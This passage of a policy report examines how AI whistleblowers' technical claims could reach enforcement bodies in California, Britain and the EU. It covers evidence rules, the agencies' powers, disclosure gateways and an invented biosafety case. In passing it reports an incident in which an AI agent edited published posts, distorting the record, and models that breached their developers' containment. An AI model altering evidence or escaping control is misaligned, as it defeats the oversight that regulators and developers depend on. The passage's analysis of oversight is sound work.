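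If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would come to only $400,000. California courts can instead count misleading communications or the consumers they reached, which could make the total far higher. Florida, which sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* lists suppressing internal safety warnings among the allegations. Such warnings can be valuable evidence even when the people who wrote them never contact a government. A dated email telling managers that a safeguard does not work helps show what the company knew when it told the public otherwise.

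### What the other agencies enforce

| Agency | Main duty it could enforce | Technical question it would face | Technical capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Follow the published framework; report incidents; make no false safety statements | Did the model cross a threshold, or contradict a published result? | Lawyers who can hire outside experts |
| New York Attorney General and new AI office | Publish safety plans; report incidents within 72 hours | Much the same as in California | An office whose duties begin in 2027 |
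| FTC | Do not deceive consumers or treat them unfairly | Does the product perform as advertised? | An Office of Technology, created in 2023 |
| Ofcom | Protect users of online services from illegal and harmful content | Does the service produce or spread such content, and do its protections work? | About 100 technologists |
| ICO | Handle personal data lawfully, fairly and securely | Does the model reveal or misuse personal data? | In-house specialists and power to demand technical reports |

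New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also sets up an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, to assess large developers and report on them every year. The duties start on 1 January 2027, so an insider who found a breach today could not rely on the act. Illinois has passed a similar law.

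The FTC's case is strongest when a company publishes a number. In 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when testing on general content had found 53%. A frontier developer's claim that its model "resists misuse" would be harder to check. The FTC would also have to show that the claim was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them, which would be difficult if the claim appeared in a long technical safety report read mostly by specialists. The commission's technologists work on investigations across most of the economy and have no standing access to unreleased models.

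Ofcom has stronger powers over a narrower subject. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and it can require a company to carry out a test and let officials watch the results remotely. Ofcom reports that about 60 of its technologists are AI specialists. But the Online Safety Act applies mainly to search engines and to services on which users share content, so a stand-alone chatbot can fall outside it. The previous prime minister promised in February 2026 to bring all chatbots under the act's duties on illegal content. That change would still not help an insider who reports that an unreleased model can plan a cyberattack, because the model has no users to protect.

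The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. In February, one of its senior officials told lawmakers that it had recently gained powers to demand technical reports on models and summon witnesses (Hersey, 2026, *UK data watchdog to use new powers*). An investigator of an insider's claim would want much the same powers, and the ICO, unlike the AI Security Institute, can use them without the company's consent. However, it can use them only where personal data is at stake. An insider could bring the ICO evidence that a model recites private medical records, but not evidence that it explains how to grow a pathogen.

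Britain has no equivalent of SB 53 to cover the rest. In September 2026 *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, described the legal landscape as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody coordinating them. The committee, whose members come from both houses, called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator.

### What counts as proof

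In civil cases on both sides of the Atlantic, an agency must normally prove its allegations on the balance of probabilities, meaning that they are more likely true than not, but it can start a case with less evidence. Bonta's complaint makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for allegations the state expects to prove later.

A company's own documents are the easiest evidence to use against it. American courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true, because the other side cannot question the person who made it. They make an exception for a party's own statements when an opponent uses them. That exception covers OpenAI's admission about the 80 incidents but not an anonymous insider's account, so the agency would need the insider to testify or use the account as a lead to better evidence.

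An agency usually needs an expert to present test results in court. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets people testify as experts if they are qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side calling them must also show that their opinion probably rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges have asked whether the method can be tested, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results, what standards control its use, and how widely the field accepts it.

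Bonta's case is in state court, where California's own rules apply. Judges there also exclude speculative expert opinion. For a new scientific technique, they may require proof that the relevant scientific community generally accepts it and that the witness used the correct procedures. General acceptance could be the hardest condition for a young field to meet. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that AI evaluation lacked a rigorous science. The governor had commissioned that report and the legislature praised its principles in SB 53, which could make the statement especially useful to a company's lawyers.

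Government reports are easier to admit in federal court. Rule 803(8) admits factual findings from a legally authorised investigation in a civil case, even if the people who wrote them do not testify, unless the other side shows they are untrustworthy. The Supreme Court has held that these findings can include conclusions and opinions drawn from the investigation. Lawyers could still dispute whether a voluntary test by the US centre counts as an investigation. California's equivalent is narrower. It admits officials' timely records of acts, conditions and events, which would help with test logs, but a conclusion such as "the safeguards are inadequate" would probably need an expert to testify.

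Under the civil procedure rules of England and Wales, a party needs the court's permission to use expert evidence, and experts owe their first duty to the court, whoever pays them. Their reports must name whoever ran any test they rely on, give that person's qualifications, and say whether the expert supervised the test. Hearsay is admissible in civil cases, though judges may give it less weight. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the Court of Appeal allowed a victim's family to use an official air accident report in a claim against the pilot. The same reasoning could apply to the AI Security Institute's reports, since its staff also investigate technical failures without deciding who is legally to blame.

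Ofcom and the ICO reach their own decisions before any judge sees the evidence. The recipient of an ICO fine can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which can reconsider the facts and may accept evidence that an ordinary civil court would exclude. That makes a technical report easier to introduce, but the tribunal still has to find it convincing.

### How an evaluation report measures up

The testing bodies would have little trouble finding qualified witnesses. Showing that those witnesses were unbiased would be harder, because a company's lawyers would ask about the evaluators' former employers, shares and public statements.

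Test results are harder to repeat with AI models because models do not give the same answer every time. If a model behaves well in all ten runs that the British institute usually does for a task, its true rate of misbehaviour on that task could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Running hundreds of tasks gives a better overall estimate, but only for situations that resemble the tasks. A finding that a model can do something harmful is easier to defend, because ten working recipes for a toxin prove that the model can produce such recipes, however many times it refused.

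An agency also needs to know which model the testers examined, because a legal claim concerns a particular product on a particular date and testers often receive an earlier version. A developer can compute a digital fingerprint of the file that holds the model's parameters, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file. Testers who reach the model only through the company's servers cannot compute the fingerprint, so they depend on the company to tell them which version answered. A careful report would include the version name, the date, the system instructions and the active safeguards, along with the company's written confirmation of each.

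The court will also ask who kept the logs and whether anyone could have changed them. After the July 2026 incident, an investigator who looked only at the live pages would have seen the agent's edited versions of the posts. Testers need copies made at the time and stored where neither the model nor the company can reach them.

Openness is the hardest requirement to reconcile with safety. The British institute keeps its high-risk tasks secret, but a company facing a large fine would demand to see the questions, the answers and the grading. Judges can let only the lawyers and their experts see this material, or close part of a hearing. Even then, the testing body would be showing its tasks to representatives of the company whose future models it wants to test.

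## Who may receive an insider's technical claim

Whether the law protects an insider from dismissal often depends on who receives the evidence. Giving a document to a state prosecutor can be a protected disclosure, while giving the same document to a government laboratory can be a breach of contract.

| Law | Whom it protects | What the report must concern | Outside recipients | Does a testing body qualify? |
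|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | State Attorney General; "a federal authority" | CAISSI probably; the British institute no |
| California's general labour law | All employees | A violation of law | Government and law enforcement agencies | CAISSI yes; the British institute doubtful |
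| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Workers, including agency staff | Crime, danger to anyone's health or safety, and other listed wrongdoing | Bodies on an official list; others on stricter conditions | The British institute only on the stricter conditions |
| EU whistleblower directive | Staff, former staff, contractors and others | A breach of EU law in certain fields, including the AI Act | National authorities and EU bodies | The AI Office, which can also evaluate models |
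| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees | A violation of law, or a "substantial and specific" danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Unclear |

### California's Senate Bill 53

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for certain reports and from using contracts to prevent them. According to the text reproduced by FindLaw, the employee may report outside the company to the state Attorney General or "a federal authority". Inside the company, the employee may tell a manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

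CAISSI belongs to a federal agency, so a report to it probably counts as a report to a federal authority. A company's lawyers could argue that an "authority" must have power over the subject, which CAISSI lacks. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that no federal body has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks, so almost none would qualify under that reading. The British institute is not a federal authority, and neither is California's Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives the companies' incident reports. An employee who reports a danger to the office has to rely on the state's general labour law, which protects only reports of illegal conduct.

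California's SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this probably includes most staff whose work relates to safety, but a court could limit it to a small team. Contractors and outside evaluators are not covered, although companies often hire them to look for weaknesses in models, and they may have the best evidence for a technical claim. Senate Bill 1047, a broader bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

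The threshold of harm is also high. LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, and that hundreds of deaths might not count either if they came from separate incidents. The definition excludes any cyberattack that a person directs, whatever its scale. An engineer who finds that a model lets ordinary criminals shut down hospital networks therefore gets no protection for reporting the danger itself. To be protected, the engineer would have to find and report a violation of law, perhaps a misleading claim to customers. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends that lawmakers leave the kinds of risk covered open-ended.

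In court, employees who qualify need only show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge can stop the retaliation while the case continues. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with $1 million for other breaches of SB 53, so the employee's lawsuit is the greater risk to a company.

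Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and brief officers and directors every quarter. An employee can use the channel in good faith but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI points out that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under the section if the company retaliates.

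### The British list of prescribed persons

According to the government's *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers factsheet*, British law protects workers who make a disclosure if they reasonably believe it is in the public interest and concerns certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as a crime or a danger to even one person's health and safety. Workers can tell their employer or a lawyer. The simplest route outside the company is to a "prescribed person", a body or official that ministers have named to receive disclosures on particular subjects.

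The AI Security Institute was not on the government's list of prescribed persons, *Whistleblowing*, on 26 November 2025. The list included several ministers for their own subjects, but not the technology secretary, whose department then housed the institute. An order that took effect on 2 June 2026 added more bodies, including the regulators of solicitors and of private security firms, according to the *Whistleblowing* update history. The institute is unlikely to be among them because it is not a regulator, and the government's *Whistleblowing prescribed persons guidance* explains that the bodies on the list usually oversee a sector, often as its regulator.

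An insider therefore has to choose among bodies set up for other purposes. Ofcom and the ICO take reports only within their own fields, which exclude most claims about dangerous capabilities. The Health and Safety Executive and local councils take reports about dangers to the public from people's work. Councils normally enforce health and safety law in ordinary offices, so the borough council may be the proper recipient of a warning that a model being developed in a London office could help design a pathogen.

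The insider could still go to the institute, but on stricter conditions. *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, another government guide, lists several situations in which a wider disclosure can qualify. The worker may have already told the employer or a prescribed person much the same thing, there may be no prescribed person for the subject and a reasonable fear that the employer would destroy evidence, or the failure may be exceptionally serious, which a tribunal would have to decide afterwards. The worker must also reasonably believe the allegation is substantially true, and the disclosure must be reasonable. Tribunals can consider who received it, and a government institute with secure systems should seem a more reasonable choice than a newspaper. The safest course is to tell the employer first, which also gives the company time to prepare.

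A place on the list would remove most of these conditions. When the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA, 2026) joined the list, paralegals, clerks and trainees at law firms gained protection for reporting directly to the SRA. The Security Industry Authority (SIA, 2026) redesigned its reporting form to collect information it could use in investigations and prosecutions.

Ministers now have an opportunity to reconsider the list, because the government is consulting on the whole whistleblowing framework until 8 January 2027 (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Whistleblowing*, 2026). The consultation also proposes financial rewards, but only for people who report economic crime to the Serious Fraud Office.

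### The EU directive and the AI Office's reporting tool

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more people than either of the other laws. It covers staff, former staff, job applicants, contractors, shareholders, people who help them, and relatives, whom SB 53 leaves out. LawAI considers that omission a strong deterrent to reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

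A person who reports must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach of EU law in a field the directive covers. The directive began covering breaches of the AI Act on 2 August 2026. It sets no minimum number of deaths, but danger alone is not enough. In practice, this excludes fewer reports than it may seem to, because the AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company that ignores such a risk has probably broken the law.

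The AI Office, which can evaluate AI models and fine their developers, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model's developer can use it to send documents anonymously in any official EU language, and officials can ask them follow-up questions without learning their identities.

The directive is of limited value to many of these insiders because they work in California or London, and it takes effect through the national laws of EU member states. An engineer in San Francisco who lost a job after writing to EU authorities in Brussels would probably have to sue under Californian law, which does not clearly protect reports to a foreign authority.

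### The bills in Congress

The United States has no general federal law that protects whistleblowers in private companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes in some form. The draft Great American AI Act contains its own protections. All three were still proposals on 20 August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues compared them.

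They consider Grassley's bill the strongest, because it covers a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Federal employees have worked under that standard for decades, and courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The defence bill version adds contractors.

The bill, as Grassley introduced it, protects reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the federal Attorney General and Congress. CAISI is neither a regulator nor a law enforcement agency, so the bill might not protect an AI insider who warned only CAISI. Congress could settle this by naming CAISI in the text.

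In June 2026, OpenAI published a rival blueprint for a federal framework that would replace state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, and protect whistleblowers who report "severe risk". Khan (2026) objects in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the blueprint never defines that term. Khan also warns that Congress could override the state laws years before the federal system works. Covered employees in California would then lose protection they already have.

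### Trade secrets and classified information

The best proof of a technical claim is usually an internal test log, a transcript or a draft report, and the company will call these trade secrets. Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that property rights in algorithms obstruct outside scrutiny and that whistleblower protection could restore some balance. One of her examples is Christopher Wylie, who risked liability for breaking nondisclosure agreements when he revealed how the firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested millions of Facebook profiles. Federal inquiries followed the disclosure.

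The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An insider could therefore give CAISI a log that contradicts the company's published safety report. The immunity would not clearly cover a log that showed only a dangerous capability the company had lawfully disclosed. It would not cover a direct disclosure to the British institute, because its staff are not American officials.

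The act does not excuse anyone who accesses files without permission, and neither it nor SB 53 settles how much an employee may copy. Instead of copying a document, a cautious insider can describe it precisely, with its date, author and location, and let the recipient demand it. This works with an attorney general but not with a testing body, which has no subpoena power.

British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. A disclosure is not protected if making it is a crime, for example under the Official Secrets Acts. The EU directive allows people to reveal trade secrets when they have reasonable grounds to think it necessary to expose a breach, but it does not override national rules on classified information.

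Enforcement agencies are usually better placed than safety institutes to receive an insider's claim, but the reverse is true when the evidence is classified. An insider with a security clearance may give classified evidence only to people who have both a clearance and an official need for it. A state attorney general's lawyers ordinarily have neither, and SB 53 cannot authorise a disclosure that federal criminal law forbids. The few lawful recipients of a claim about a classified weapons evaluation may include either CAISI, which can test models in classified facilities, or one of its partner agencies.

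### Thirty earlier whistleblower cases

There is little evidence on what insiders need from a recipient. The most useful study is *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). It draws its cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one compiled by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers, and the other by Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews, press reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the steps the person took, their motives and what happened to them afterwards.

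At least 87% of the whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% suffered career damage. The ranges allow for cases where the sources were unclear. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last one outside. Only four sought anonymity, and two of those later lost it.

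The sample contains only well-known cases in which the whistleblower got the warning out, so it cannot show why other warnings failed, and it probably understates how many people want anonymity. Beri and Baker acknowledge both limits. They focus on how an office could attract reports rather than how it should process them, and they do not measure whether recipients understood the warnings.

The closest figure is for trust, where doubt that anyone would act on the report was a deterrent in 40% to 83% of cases. Beri and Baker could tell whether this doubt was present for only 17 cases, and it was present in 12 of them. Recipients who cannot follow a technical claim are unlikely to act on it, which is a reason to involve experts. But an expert without legal powers may also disappoint the insider, so the figure doesn't show whether expertise or authority matters more.

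Technical understanding is probably more important for claims about AI than it was for the cases in the sample. Fraud and safety violations were the most common kinds of wrongdoing in those cases, and at least 90% of the whistleblowers already knew the general scope of the wrongdoing. An AI insider who has seen one alarming test run may not know whether it reveals a danger, and a lawyer reading the insider's report would know even less. Beri and Baker recommend an advice service to help people decide whether they have reasonable cause to report, and a testing body's staff would be well suited to give that advice.

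They also warn against understaffing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and critics estimate that 30 to 50 people sift them, or roughly 500 to 830 tips each. An AI office would receive far fewer, but checking a single one could take a team of testers weeks.

### Whether testing bodies should be official recipients

Britain could make its institute an official recipient by adding it to the list of prescribed persons, and Congress could name CAISI in a whistleblower law. The main argument for these changes is that both bodies can understand technical claims. LawAI wants California's Attorney General and emergency office to gain access to specialised expertise to evaluate reports of catastrophic risk. The institutes could at least investigate a danger that is still legal because, unlike the Attorney General, they don't need a violation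 before they act.

The institute's lack of regulatory power is a poor reason to leave it off the British list, which already includes the NSPCC, a children's charity, and the chief executive of the Criminal Cases Review Commission. The Commission investigates possible miscarriages of justice, but only the courts can overturn a conviction.

The institute's dependence on AI companies is a better reason. A developer that learned of an investigation could send the testers fewer models, or none. The institute would then lose its routine testing of later models because it had checked one claim. Even honest staff could hesitate. Ministers also prize the access, which the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called "really, really unique", according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation*. Khan sees a similar weakness in the United States, where the government lacks its own model access, frontier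 methods and technical talent. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the centre would develop its methods with the companies it measures.

Defenders of the idea can reply that companies benefit from government testing, and that a company that withdrew right after a complaint would look guilty. This is only partly convincing, because Anthropic could point to its work with the US government when it withheld Mythos 5.1, and another company could find an equally respectable explanation.

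Testers often have the model already, so they can try out an alleged weakness in a released product without asking its maker for anything new. A separate intake team could pass them the technical question without the insider's name. But this does not help when the claim is about an internal model that the testers have never seen.

Compulsory access would address more of the problem. Narayan told Reuters that Britain would consider regulation to force testing before release if necessary. OpenAI's blueprint proposes mandatory evaluation by the American centre, but the centre could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the centre missed its deadline. Even a stronger version would not cover models that a company uses internally and never plans to release, unless lawmakers extended the duty to them.

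The objection about dependence is a weak reason to deny protection to someone who reports to a testing body, because an engineer fired for telling the institute still needs protection even if the institute might have been too timid to help. The objection is mainly a reason not to rely on a testing body alone. The law could protect reports to both testing bodies and enforcement agencies, and let insiders send the same claim to both. A company could then gain little by pressuring the testers, because an agency with the power to demand records would already have the claim.

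## How a technical report could pass from a testing body to an enforcement agency

An insider who warns both a testing body and an enforcement agency still depends on the two being able to share what they know. They need lawful ways for the testing body to send the agency its findings when it confirms a danger, and for the agency to ask the testing body for help with claims it cannot judge.

### Five forms of hand-over

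In the simplest form of cooperation, a tester informally advises an enforcement lawyer on how evaluations work and which records a company normally keeps. A lawyer who learns that evaluators usually save a transcript of every run will demand the transcripts as well as the summary. Neither side needs a special legal power, as long as the tester reveals nothing confidential about a particular company.

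An agency can also borrow staff from a testing body, which requires an agreement with the tester's employer and a check for conflicts of interest. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows federal agencies to assign employees to a state government, initially for up to two years, so a CAISI scientist could work for California's Attorney General. Borrowed scientists can use their skills in the new job, but they must still keep the secrets that companies shared with their old office.

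An enforcement agency with a question about a particular model can commission a test if it has the power to hire experts and show them company material, and if the testers have authority to work for others. The Economy Act allows one federal agency to pay another for work, and the law governing NIST allows it to serve state governments too. In Britain, Ofcom can appoint a "skilled person" under the Online Safety Act to report on a regulated service at the provider's expense, and the AI Security Institute would probably qualify for that role. The agency may be able to compel the company to cooperate with a commissioned test, which the testers could not do alone.

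In a formal referral, the testing body sends a file to an enforcement agency and asks it to act. If the file contains company secrets, the testing body needs a disclosure gateway, meaning a legal power to share them. The agency must also have jurisdiction over the subject. It can still decline to act after reading the file.

A law can require the enforcement agency to answer a testing body's referral by a deadline, ideally with reasons if it declines to act. The two bodies could also agree to this without a law, but an outsider could rarely enforce their agreement in court. Some older safety bodies in other industries are entitled by law to a reply. In AI, the closest equivalent is the EU's qualified alert.

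### Secrecy rules and disclosure gateways

Companies lend unreleased models to testing bodies under agreements that promise confidentiality. Governments have published few of the detailed terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether any agreement lets a testing body refer its findings to an enforcement agency.

American testers also face criminal penalties. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential business information without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. If a developer's agreement with CAISI is a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract between companies and federal laboratories, another statute forbids the laboratory from disclosing the developer's trade secrets and allows it to keep some results of the joint work secret for up to five years.

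A CAISSI scientist who emailed a damaging result to California's Attorney General could therefore be committing a crime. The Attorney General could not force CAISSI to hand over the result, because state courts generally cannot enforce subpoenas against federal agencies. As Commerce Department employees, CAISSI scientists also need official permission to testify in lawsuits that do not involve the federal government. They could more easily tell the Bureau of Industry and Security, because the information would stay within the department.

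The British institute has no founding statute, so it has no statutory gateway of its own for sharing information. It can pass on a company's secrets if the company consents, if their agreement allows it, or if the public interest outweighs the duty of confidence. The Court of Appeal accepted the public interest argument in *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), when it allowed the press to use internal documents that two former employees had taken from the maker of a breath-testing machine. The documents cast doubt on the accuracy of the machine, which police used to convict drivers. A regulator would be an even more suitable recipient than a newspaper, but officials could not be certain that the argument would succeed until a judge ruled on it.

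Secrecy laws also restrict what enforcement agencies can show to testers. Ofcom's staff commit an offence if they disclose information about a business without its consent, unless an exception in the Communications Act 2003 applies. One exception covers disclosures that help Ofcom do its own job, so Ofcom could show a company's records to the institute to get help with an investigation, but not just because the institute would find them useful. The ICO works under a similar rule. The FTC can share confidential material with law enforcement agencies that certify they will protect it, but CAISSI enforces no law, so the FTC would probably have to bring in CAISSI's scientists as its own staff or consultants to show them such material.

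| From | To | Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Federal government, other state agencies | SB 53 allows the office to send on covered employees' reports after considering the risks to trade secrets and security |
| FTC | Federal and state law enforcement | FTC Act, if the recipient certifies confidentiality and law enforcement use |
| Ofcom | Experts who help with its work | Communications Act 2003 |
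| European Commission | National authorities; foreign regulators under confidentiality arrangements | AI Act |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ofcom, ICO | None of its own; consent, contract or the public interest |
| CAISSI | State attorneys general | Apparently none |

SB 53 allows California's Attorney General to send an engineer's warning to CAISI, but has no provision for CAISI to send its findings back. In both Britain and the United States, enforcement agencies can share information with testing bodies more easily than testing bodies can share it with them. An enforcement agency therefore has better legal support for commissioning a test than for referring a warning to the testers.

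The insider's identity needs separate protection. Under the EU's whistleblower directive, authorities need the person's consent to reveal it to anyone beyond the staff who handle the report, unless the law requires disclosure for an investigation or trial. American law lets the government withhold the names of people who report violations to law enforcement, but an engineer who told only CAISI might not qualify. Removing the name may not be enough to hide the insider. If only four people saw a test result and an agency asks the company for it by date, the company can narrow its search to those four.

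Testers can reduce the risk of exposing an insider by reproducing the insider's result on a released model. They can then refer their own finding to the enforcement agency without mentioning who prompted them to look. If they cannot reproduce the result, the referral has to rely on the insider's documents, which the company may recognise.

### The EU's qualified alert

The EU has a written procedure for technical experts to alert an enforcement agency to a dangerous model. The experts sit on a scientific panel of 60 members, whom the European Commission appointed in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. During their terms, they may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. According to the Commission, most are academics, and the chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI, and Hilton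 signed the 2024 open letter on the right to warn.

The European Commission's *Article 90*, which reproduces part of the AI Act, allows the panel to issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the legal conditions for a model with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A successful alert on the second ground can bring a model under the Act's strictest duties for the first time.

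An alert must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it thinks relevant, including information it gathered itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires more than half of the members to approve an alert, so a full panel needs 31 votes. It then gives the AI Office two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model, request changes or close the alert. If the Office asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only when the information arrives.

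The AI Office must reach a decision on an alert from the panel, but it does not have to act. The regulation requires it to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request to obtain information from a company, but not when it closes an alert. The regulation also does not clearly require it to publish the alert, so outsiders might never learn that the panel raised one and the AI Office dismissed it. If the AI Office does act, a rapporteur and two other panel members advise the Commission on the measures.

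Panel members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, and nothing prevents them from using a document that an engineer sends them. However, the regulation does not create a channel for insiders to reach the panel or require the AI Office to pass on their reports. The panel can hold hearings, but the Commission must publish who took part, so an insider who needs anonymity can't use them. With the support of a third of its members, the panel can also ask the AI Office to demand documents from a company, but only the rapporteur and contributors for that task may see them.

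No alert had become public by early December 2026. In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission expected to rely on alerts to monitor models during the year before its full powers began. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so alerts could have helped only in the last two months before enforcement began on 2 August (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

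So far, the panel has influenced enforcement through advice. The Commission called a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that panel members then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed in response. The incidents were already public, so the AI Office did not need an alert to learn of them. A qualified alert would be more useful for a danger that only insiders know about.

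### One claim in three systems

In this invented example, an engineer who works on biological safety at a large developer in San Francisco makes a claim about a new model. In an internal trial, people without scientific training who used the model did so well at planning the production of a pathogen that the model crossed the danger threshold in the company's published framework. The company had promised stronger safeguards above that threshold, but it released the model with its ordinary ones. Its public safety report described several smaller trials but omitted this one. Customers in Britain, California and the EU can all use the model.

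| Step | Britain | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | AI Security Institute, informally | Attorney General | AI Office |
| Preserving evidence | Nobody with a clear power | Attorney General | AI Office, through a demand for information |
| Request for a test | The institute decides for itself | Attorney General asks CAISSI or private experts | AI Office, with or without an alert |
| Access to the right version | The company, if it agrees | A court, after the state sues | Commission, by binding decision |
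| Written finding | The institute | The state's experts | AI Office or experts it appoints |
| Legal hook | Probably none | SB 53 | AI Act |
| Action | Ministers ask the company to change | A judge imposes penalties or orders | Commission fines the company or restricts the model |

The British institute could start work on the day the engineer called, because the model is on sale. It could show that the model gives dangerous help. But the claim also concerns an earlier internal version and the records of a trial. The company could refuse to share these, and the institute could not order it to preserve them.

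Suppose the company cooperates and the institute confirms the whole claim in writing. The matter then stops for lack of a legal basis for enforcement, because the claim falls outside the fields of Ofcom and the ICO. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies for misleading consumers, but it would face the same difficulty as the FTC, since few consumers read technical safety reports. Ministers could press the company to strengthen its safeguards, and it might well do so, but the omission from the report would probably go unpunished.

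In California, the engineer's job probably makes them a covered employee, and the Attorney General can act on the report at once. A careful office would tell the company to preserve the records of every threshold test on several models, so that the letter does not single out one trial. The office could then subpoena the trial report and compare it with the published report.

If the company says the trial was flawed, the Attorney General could send the engineer's report to CAISSI and ask for a test, but CAISSI could refuse, and secrecy law could prevent it from sending back anything useful. Private experts could test the released product, but they would probably have to wait to examine the internal version until the state had sued. California's civil procedure rules would then let the state demand to inspect and test electronic material that the company holds. The matter would therefore stop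 at the request for a test unless the documents were strong enough to justify a lawsuit. Ziosi concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

The EU's procedure has the fewest gaps. The engineer would report anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* rather than the AI Office's ordinary complaint form, which requires a name and contact details. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the AI Office restricts internal access to the reports and has deadlines for replying, the longest of which are three to six months.

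The AI Office could then demand the records of all threshold trials. The company can be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer, so leaving the trial out a second time would be a new violation. The AI Office has already moved from voluntary to compulsory requests with OpenAI and Anthropic, after judging the documents they had supplied insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

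If the records did not settle the matter, the AI Office could evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it, under the European Commission's *Article 92*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand any access that the company's own employees have, including to the model's parameters and the servers that run it. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging, so that it cannot work out from the testers' questions what they suspect. But a request for access must state its purpose and reasons, which could give a clue about the insider.

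When it appoints experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The rule protects the experts' independence, but it could make it harder to appoint the organisations that know the models best and regularly test them for developers.

The engineer faces the greatest risk later, when the company gains access to the Commission's evidence. Before fining the company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can then see the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. A few outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the company can see nearly the whole file without redactions, but they may not share it with the company. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosure would harm the person who supplied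 it more than it would help the company's defence.

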